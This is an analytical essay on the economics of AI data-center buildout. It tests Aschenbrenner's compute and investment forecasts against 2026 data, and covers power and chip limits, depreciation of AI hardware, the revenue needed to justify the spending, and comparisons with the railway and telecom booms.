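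Aschenbrenner expects companies to build trillion-dollar clusters mainly for the revenue. In his account, each tenfold increase in AI investment has earned enough to justify the next one. White-collar workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year worldwide, so a system that automated even a fraction of their work would pay for the trillion-dollar cluster. If revenue fell short, he thinks national security could lead the government to step in.

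So far, companies have supplied the money. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a review of his forecasts, finds that Congress has not appropriated trillions for computing and that the leading AI labs have not merged into a national project. The Genesis Mission, a November 2025 executive order, used the language of the Manhattan Project but relied on existing national laboratories. Stargate, the $500 billion data center plan, involves OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX. Aschenbrenner expected the government to take over by 2027 or 2028, so that forecast could still come true.

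### Power and chips

Aschenbrenner accepts that an economy that can afford a cluster may still be unable to build it, and he calls power "probably the single biggest constraint" on supply. A 100-gigawatt cluster would use over 20% of US electricity production, which had grown by barely 5% in a decade. If total investment grew as he projects, AI worldwide would use as much electricity in 2030 as the United States produced in 2024.

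He proposes powering the clusters with natural gas. The Marcellus and Utica shale fields around Pennsylvania already produced enough to generate 150 gigawatts with ordinary generators, or 250 gigawatts with more efficient combined-cycle plants. He estimates that a 100-gigawatt cluster would need about 1,200 new wells, which 40 drilling rigs could complete in ten months. His figures for gas output and plant efficiency imply 1,400 to 2,400 wells, which would take 12 to 20 months to drill but would still be feasible.

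He expected the turbines to be harder, though manageable at about $100 billion for 100 gigawatts, with combined-cycle plants taking about two years to build. This part of the argument has run into the most trouble. Companies did turn to gas, as he predicted. Meta has ordered ten gas plants for its Hyperion campus in Louisiana, and developers have planned more than 250 gigawatts of new gas capacity nationwide. But according to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, the wait for the largest turbines has reached six years, so one ordered now could arrive in 2032.

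Aschenbrenner blames climate commitments and slow permitting for the difficulty of powering the clusters, and calls these barriers "entirely self-made". Faster permits would help with power lines and sites, but they would not shorten the wait for turbines. Splitting a training run across many sites, which Aschenbrenner mentions as a key uncertainty, would help more because no single site would need all the power.

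He considers chips a smaller constraint. AI chips made up less than 10% of the most advanced production at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most leading chips, so their output could grow by displacing chips for phones and laptops. By 2030, the growth he projects would require four times TSMC's 2024 capacity. The company had taken five years to double its output and would have to expand at least twice as fast, building dozens of factories at about $20 billion each. He thinks the total cost, including memory and packaging, could exceed $1 trillion.

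### What a project on Apollo's scale could train

Berg and Ho, writing for Epoch AI, asked how large a model the United States could train if it treated AI as a national project. They assumed that the government would start the project, pool the private sector's chips and invest the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or Apollo did at its peak. They put that share at 0.4% for the Manhattan Project and 0.8% for Apollo, which would mean investing $122 billion or $244 billion a year. The 0.8% covers all of NASA and is about twice Apollo's own share.

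They measured training in FLOP, the individual arithmetic operations that a computer performs, and made their first estimate as follows:

1. Spend $244 billion a year for three years, with 80% going to hardware.
2. Start from the H100's computing power per dollar and improve it by 30% a year.
3. Run all the chips for 100 days at 40% of their maximum speed, using a lower-precision number format that doubles the speed.

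The first estimate is 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP, and using Apollo's own 0.4% would halve it. The second is based on projected Nvidia sales in the United States and assumes that the project takes over most of the chips. This gives 27 million H100-equivalents and about 3 × 10^29 FLOP. Berg and Ho settled on 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027, which is about 10,000 times the training computation of GPT-4 and roughly two years ahead of the existing trend.

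The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average demand. Developers already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government could direct that power to the project under the Defense Production Act, which lets it put its orders ahead of other customers'. Berg and Ho assumed ample money and political support. They also warned that a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips, and that more spending couldn't easily speed up the smaller test runs needed before a very large one.

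Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta will together spend about three times that $244 billion budget in 2026, without a national project. A government could still help by pooling the country's chips, which Berg and Ho estimate would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power, even with no new spending.

### The forecasts so far

Aschenbrenner's forecast of total investment has been too low. He expected $500 billion in 2026, but the same four companies had spent over $515 billion by the end of September, by Fitzgerald's count. Some of that was not for AI, but Goldman estimates AI investment alone at about $1 trillion worldwide for the year, a level Aschenbrenner expected in 2027.

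His projected growth rate was more accurate than his starting figure. He projected a 3.3-fold rise in spending from 2024 to 2026, and the four companies' yearly spending has nearly tripled over that period, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). But his figure of $150 billion for 2024 was already low. Nordvig's estimate for that year was 0.8% of US GDP, or about $230 billion.

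The $2 trillion forecast for 2028 is feasible. Goldman expects AI investment in the United States to be 2.8% of GDP that year, which would mean about $1.7 trillion worldwide if the American share stayed at 58%. The $8 trillion forecast for 2030 looks much less likely, since spending would have to more than quadruple from that level in two years. Aschenbrenner supported his forecasts by citing the chipmaker AMD, which projected a $400 billion market for AI chips in 2027. AMD now expects a $1 trillion market for computing hardware in 2030, which implies about $1.75 trillion in total AI spending by the ratio he used to convert from chip sales.

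The forecast that a single cluster would reach one gigawatt and cost tens of billions of dollars in 2026 was accurate. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest data center, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had 1,037 megawatts of computing capacity in November. At the $44 billion per gigawatt given in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, it would have cost about $46 billion. The match is only approximate, because companies don't necessarily devote a whole data center to one training run.

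Aschenbrenner's forecast of a 10-gigawatt cluster in 2028 is probably too high. The largest site on Epoch's list, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts that year, and the five largest planned sites together come to only 9.1 gigawatts. More efficient chips could bring Fairwater close to the 10 million H100-equivalents he expected, but only if Berg and Ho's assumptions about efficiency hold.

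AGI Friday's *Retrospective Book Review*, from autumn 2025, concluded that the trillion-dollar cluster was on trend because Stargate was on schedule. But Stargate's $500 billion is spread over several sites, so it is better evidence for the forecast of total investment than for the forecast of a single trillion-dollar cluster, which remains untested. Stargate's campus in Abilene, Texas, had 824 megawatts in November 2026. Fairwater will cost roughly $100 billion by Epoch's ratio, and to meet the 2030 forecast someone would have to finish a cluster ten times as expensive about two years after Fairwater.

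## Objections from asset life and revenue

Aschenbrenner treats railway spending and AI spending as equivalent if they take the same share of GDP. Critics object that rails last for decades, while chips become outdated within years and companies have to keep buying them. They also object that AI earns much less than the spending requires, which weakens his premise that expected revenue gives companies a reason to spend.

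### How much of the spending lasts

Kedrosky raised the first objection in July 2025, writing that AI data centers "are not railroads" but "short-lived, asset-intensive facilities" whose owners must replace hardware often to protect their margins (quoted in Willison 2025). Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton, compares asset lifetimes in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*. According to Kshirsagar, railroad tracks from the 1880s were still viable in the 1920s, power plants from the 1920s and 1930s lasted forty to fifty years, and much of the fiber-optic cable from the 1990s is still in use. Kshirsagar gives AI chips only one to three years, because newer chips overtake them and heavy use wears them out.

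Suppose the United States spends 3.63% of GDP a year on AI for eight years, as Van Nieuwerburgh projects. Suppose also that two-thirds goes to equipment that lasts five years and one-third to buildings and power infrastructure that last thirty, that GDP stays constant, and that each asset loses the same amount of value every year (straight-line depreciation).

At the end of the eight years, the final year's equipment still counts as new. Equipment from the four years before it retains 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of its value, and anything older is worth nothing. That adds up to three years' worth of equipment spending out of eight, or 37.5%. The structures retain 88%. In total, 54% of the outlay remains, so the country has spent 29% of a year's GDP and has assets worth about 16% of GDP. If everything lasted forty years, 91% would remain, or 26.5% of GDP.

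| Assumed life | Capital left after eight years | Capital left if spending then stops for five years |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment 3 years, structures 30 | 46% | 24% |
| Equipment 5 years, structures 30 | 54% | 24% |
| Equipment 6 years, structures 30 | 59% | 25% |
| Everything 40 years | 91% | 79% |

The last column matters most for the comparison with railroads. A country that stopped building railroads still had most of them five years later, but a country that stopped buying AI chips would by then be left mainly with buildings and power lines.

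In the eighth year of the example, 74% of AI spending only offsets depreciation, compared with 17.5% if the assets last forty years. The example is pessimistic in assuming level spending, because more of the equipment is new when spending grows fast. If spending grew by 30% a year, about 70% of the total outlay would remain undepreciated after eight years.

In *When Will AI Be Both Powerful and Profitable?*, Brightman (2026) claims that, under "plausible depreciation assumptions", more than half of the hyperscalers' projected 2026 capex replaces obsolete hardware. Fortune (2026) reports that Brightman uses a forecast of $650 billion for the year.

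That estimate requires very fast depreciation. The five hyperscalers spent $912 billion from 2022 to 2025, according to the yearly totals in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026). Writing all of it off over five years, buildings included, would come to about $180 billion in 2026. Half a year's depreciation on the 2026 purchases would add $65 billion, bringing the total to 38% of the $650 billion spent that year. For depreciation to exceed half, everything the companies buy would need an average life of about three years. More likely, most of the 2026 spending adds capacity, and replacement will take a larger share once growth slows.

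### Depreciation in the companies' accounts

Companies choose how many years to spread a server's cost over, within limits that auditors accept. Microsoft and Alphabet use six years and Meta uses five and a half, according to a slide deck from the investor DVC (2026). Amazon uses six years for most servers but has gone back to five for some, which cost it $889 million.

The choice of asset life changes when profits appear but not how much cash a company spends. If a company buys $60 billion of servers, a three-year life lowers annual profits by $20 billion for three years, while a six-year life lowers them by $10 billion for six. The longer life therefore makes profits look $10 billion higher in each of the first three years and $10 billion lower in each of the next three. If purchases grow every year, the company defers more new costs than it recognizes from earlier deferrals, so profits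 can look too high for a long time.

In November 2025, Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against the US housing market before the 2008 crisis, accused the hyperscalers of understating depreciation. He argued that Nvidia's chips have a product cycle of two to three years and estimated that the understatement would total $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. DSHR's Blog (2025), written by an early Nvidia engineer, describes a precedent in which Bitcoin miners spread the cost of their machines over five years, although one estimate put the machines' economic life at 16 months.

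Nvidia replied in a memo to analysts that its customers' depreciation schedules of four to six years match how long they use the chips. It said customers still ran the A100, released in 2020, at high utilization. The chief executive of CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said it had rebooked H100s from an expired contract at 95% of the original price. Both companies benefit if investors believe that chips last, but the rebooking is at least evidence from an actual rental deal.

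Burry's estimate relies too heavily on the product cycle, because a chip still works after Nvidia releases a better one. But Amazon's return to a five-year useful life suggests that six years was too long for some machines. The dispute matters a great deal to shareholders but much less to the comparison with railroads. Increasing the useful life from three years to six in the example raises the remaining capital from 46% to 59%, still far below 91%.

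### Whether older chips still earn money

An owner should keep running a chip as long as it earns more than it costs to operate. An H100 and its cooling draw about a kilowatt, so at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour the electricity costs about 10 cents an hour. A small fraction of the chip's original rental price can cover that, although it wouldn't repay the person who bought the chip new.

If computing power is scarce, old chips can gain value. *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, a summary of an interview with the chip analyst Dylan Patel, argues that this applies to the H100 because better software lets the same chip do more useful work. But if supply caught up with demand, the H100's price would fall because newer chips do the same work for less.

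According to the version of Brightman's article on Advisor Perspectives, an old chip in a data center with limited power is a liability because it uses megawatts that a newer chip could use more productively. This is a strong point for a company that can't get a larger grid connection. But the company would replace its chips only if the extra revenue exceeded the price of the new ones, and it could sell the old ones to someone with spare power. The old chips would become worthless only if power were short nearly everywhere.

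The buildings and grid connections should last much longer than the chips, though thirty years may be too long an estimate for the buildings. Van Nieuwerburgh notes that a traditional server rack drew 5 to 10 kilowatts, while one of Nvidia's current racks draws about 142. He adds that many existing data centers would need extensive retrofits to house the newer racks. Another increase of that size in power per rack could make today's buildings obsolete too, but their grid connections would still be valuable.

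### How much revenue the spending requires

The best-known estimate of the revenue that AI needs comes from *AI's $200B Question* (Cahn, 2023), by David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia. Cahn started from Nvidia's sales of AI chips, which were heading for a run rate of $50 billion a year. He doubled this because every dollar spent on chips required about another dollar for energy to run them. He then doubled it again, to $200 billion, so that the companies using the chips could earn a 50% margin.

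Sequoia Capital's *AI's $600B Question* (2024) repeated the calculation in June 2024, after Nvidia's sales had grown. The first doubling now covered buildings and backup generators as well as energy. *AI's $1.5T Question* (Cahn, 2026) updated the calculation to July 2026. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, Nvidia's data center revenue was $107.6 billion, about 93% of its total revenue of $115.8 billion. That is a yearly rate of $430 billion, which becomes $1.72 trillion after the two doublings.

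| Date | Nvidia's yearly data center sales | Revenue required |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | $50 billion | $200 billion |
| June 2024 | $150 billion | $600 billion |
| June 2025 | $210 billion | $840 billion |
| July 2026 | $375 billion | $1.5 trillion |
| November 2026 | $430 billion | $1.72 trillion |

The first doubling is a little high for current hardware. Van Nieuwerburgh's $8.2 billion campus holds about 1,170 Nvidia racks at $4 million each, for a total of $4.7 billion, so the whole campus costs about 1.75 times as much as its racks. Multiplying by 1.75 instead of 2 would reduce the estimate of total spending from $860 billion to about $750 billion, close to the $765 billion that Goldman Sachs derives from forecasts of Nvidia's sales. But Cahn's formula also leaves out data centers that use chips from Google or Amazon, as he points out, so the two errors partly cancel.

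The second doubling is harder to defend as a minimum because it adds a healthy margin to the revenue needed to repay the investment. Without it, the required revenue would be about $860 billion. Some margin is still necessary, because the 2026 version counts only capital spending and companies must also pay for electricity, staff and research.

Cahn defines his totals as the lifetime revenue required by one year's capex. Many readers took them as the revenue that AI must earn in a single year, which would be unfair to assets that last several years. His early articles encouraged this misreading. In 2024 he subtracted roughly $100 billion of assumed annual AI revenue from his $600 billion total and called the difference a "$500B hole", which compared a year's revenue with a lifetime requirement.

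That comparison would be right if spending were constant. If chips last five years, five years' worth of purchases would be in use at any time. Each year's purchases would have to earn a fifth of their lifetime requirement annually, so together the five would have to earn one full lifetime requirement every year. When spending is growing, the requirement for the current year is smaller. Cahn's yearly figures from 2023 to July 2026 add up to $3.1 trillion. Spread over five years, that comes to about $630 billion of required revenue in 2026, or about $480 billion if the chips bought in 2026 work for half the year on average.

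### What AI earns

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached a combined run rate of $100 billion by July. They spend most of their revenue on computing power, much of it rented from the hyperscalers. Adding the hyperscalers' cloud revenue to the labs' revenue would therefore count some of the same money twice.

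The IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog (2026) calls this circulation of money a closed loop, in which Nvidia sells chips to cloud companies, which rent them to AI labs that the cloud companies have helped to fund. The loop isn't fully closed, because outside customers also pay the labs, but they don't yet pay enough to give the labs a healthy margin. OpenAI expects to spend around $50 billion on computing power in 2026, according to court testimony cited in Where's Your Ed At's *Don't Look Up* (2026), which assumes the same for Anthropic. If that assumption is right, the two companies' computing costs for the year roughly equal their July run rate. Some of this spending is an investment, because it trains future models, but the companies still have to fund it.

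The hyperscalers also sell AI to other customers. Their cloud revenue figures don't separate these sales from ordinary cloud services, but revenue growth gives a rough estimate. *The $600B AI cloud bet just got bigger* (2026) reports that in the first quarter of 2026, Amazon's cloud revenue grew by 28% to $37.6 billion and Google's by 63% to $20.03 billion. The combined increase is about $64 billion at an annual rate. Counting all of it as AI sales to companies other than the two labs is probably generous, but the estimate leaves out Microsoft and any AI sales from before 2025.

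A reasonable guess for AI revenue in mid-2026 is therefore $165–200 billion a year, or between a quarter and two-fifths of the $480–630 billion that Cahn's assumptions require. This guess leaves out indirect gains, such as Meta's revenue from better-targeted advertising, which nobody reports separately.

Revenue is growing fast enough that the gap could close, but the companies would have bought more chips by then, which would raise the revenue they need. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* (2025) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were on track to earn a combined $20 billion in 2025, after their revenue had tripled in each of the previous two years. Another tripling from mid-2026 would bring total AI revenue to $500–600 billion. Wachter and Wachter estimate hyperscaler capex of $1.09 trillion in 2027, and doubling it as Cahn does would raise the revenue requirement for that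 year to between $850 billion and $1.1 trillion.

AI coding tools have made Cahn more optimistic that the spending can be earned back. Kedrosky doubts that their growth will last. In an interview with Thompson (2026), he discussed whether coding agents are a "sugar high", with revenue that soars while software engineers adopt them and slows once most have. Growth would then depend on whether other professions adopt them too. Todd's figures show no slowdown by September, when Anthropic alone was earning at a rate of about $65 billion a year.

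The consulting firm Bain calculated in 2025 that the industry would need $2 trillion in annual revenue by 2030 and would fall $800 billion short, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *AI buildouts need $2 trillion in annual revenue to sustain growth*. Bain expected data center investment to exceed $500 billion a year by 2030, a level the hyperscalers alone have already passed. Bain's method requires four dollars of revenue for every dollar of investment, twice Cahn's ratio, so it would give an even larger gap today.

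Aschenbrenner forecast that one large technology company would reach $100 billion a year in AI revenue by about mid-2026. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic reached that level, but no single AI lab's had. His forecast was still closer than most. Superforecasters expected the two labs to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the labs passed that figure by July. Aschenbrenner's revenue premise has therefore held up well as a forecast of growth, though there is not yet evidence that the revenue covers the cost.

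### What investors earned in earlier booms

Past booms show that a project can be large and useful but still a bad investment. British investors did well from the railway boom of the 1830s, which Odlyzko describes as a speculative mania that succeeded. The much larger mania of the 1840s went badly for investors. The lines kept carrying passengers and freight, but by 1850 British railways paid an average dividend of 1.83%, while government bonds yielded about 3%.

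Kshirsagar finds the same pattern in the United States. The Panic of 1873 bankrupted many railroads, but farmers kept the benefit of cheaper transport. Samuel Insull's utility empire collapsed in 1932 and cost investors over $2 billion, but factories kept using the electricity. WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002, and internet companies used the fiber left from the telecom boom. Kshirsagar argues that AI may not leave a similar benefit, because nobody can build a competitive business on three-year-old chips.

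Kshirsagar probably overstates his case. Buyers who paid almost nothing for used H100s could run them profitably for as long as revenue covered the cost of electricity, and the buildings and grid connections would remain. He also accepts that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could outlast the companies that trained them. But the benefit from the hardware would last years rather than decades.

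Whether AI investors will do better than railroad investors depends largely on pricing power. Cahn argued in 2024 that they would do worse because competition should push prices down toward running costs. Any company with enough money can rent out AI chips, while only so many tracks can run between two cities. Kshirsagar expects the hyperscalers to keep more of the value than railroads did, because hyperscalers charge for every use of a model, can see which applications succeed and can launch rival products. Railroads charged by weight and distance, and regulation limited their rates.

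However, regulation can't explain the early railroad losses. Kshirsagar dates the limits to a law of 1887 and says they took effect nearly two decades later, long after the Panic of 1873. Competition and overbuilding are more likely causes, and AI companies face both. The shortage of computing power is keeping their prices up for now. Cahn wrote in 2024 that the shortage had subsided, but lack of capacity was again holding back Google's cloud sales in early 2026.

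### Borrowing and expectations

The hyperscalers could once pay for data centers out of their operating cash flow, but Van Nieuwerburgh expects their combined capex to exceed it in 2026 for the first time. According to the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog, they had already raised more than $300 billion in debt in 2026, up from $136 billion in all of 2025.

Technology companies' growing use of leases and joint ventures lets them build more, but it spreads the risk of obsolescence to lenders. If a ten-year loan is backed by chips that last five years, the borrower must keep making payments after those chips stop producing revenue. Trillion-dollar spending then depends on lenders' confidence as well as the companies' profits.

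Wachter and Wachter use the spending to infer what the companies must believe. They assume that each company invests until the last dollar just breaks even. In their model, the capital that companies want rises in proportion to the AI sector's productivity. The investment expected in 2027 is justified only if that productivity has jumped by a factor of about 2.7, which would add a total of 5 percentage points to GDP growth by 2030.

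Wachter and Wachter then add a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in each of two years, to match the range of industry forecasts. The most extreme outcome adds 58 percentage points to growth by 2030, and AI makes up 39% of the economy. They warn that the companies risk bankruptcy unless expected profits grow in line with the spending.

If the companies are investing rationally, their method shows what investors expect, but not whether those expectations are right. Applied to Britain in 1847, it would have implied that railways were about to become far more profitable, but in 1850 the average dividend fell to 1.83%.
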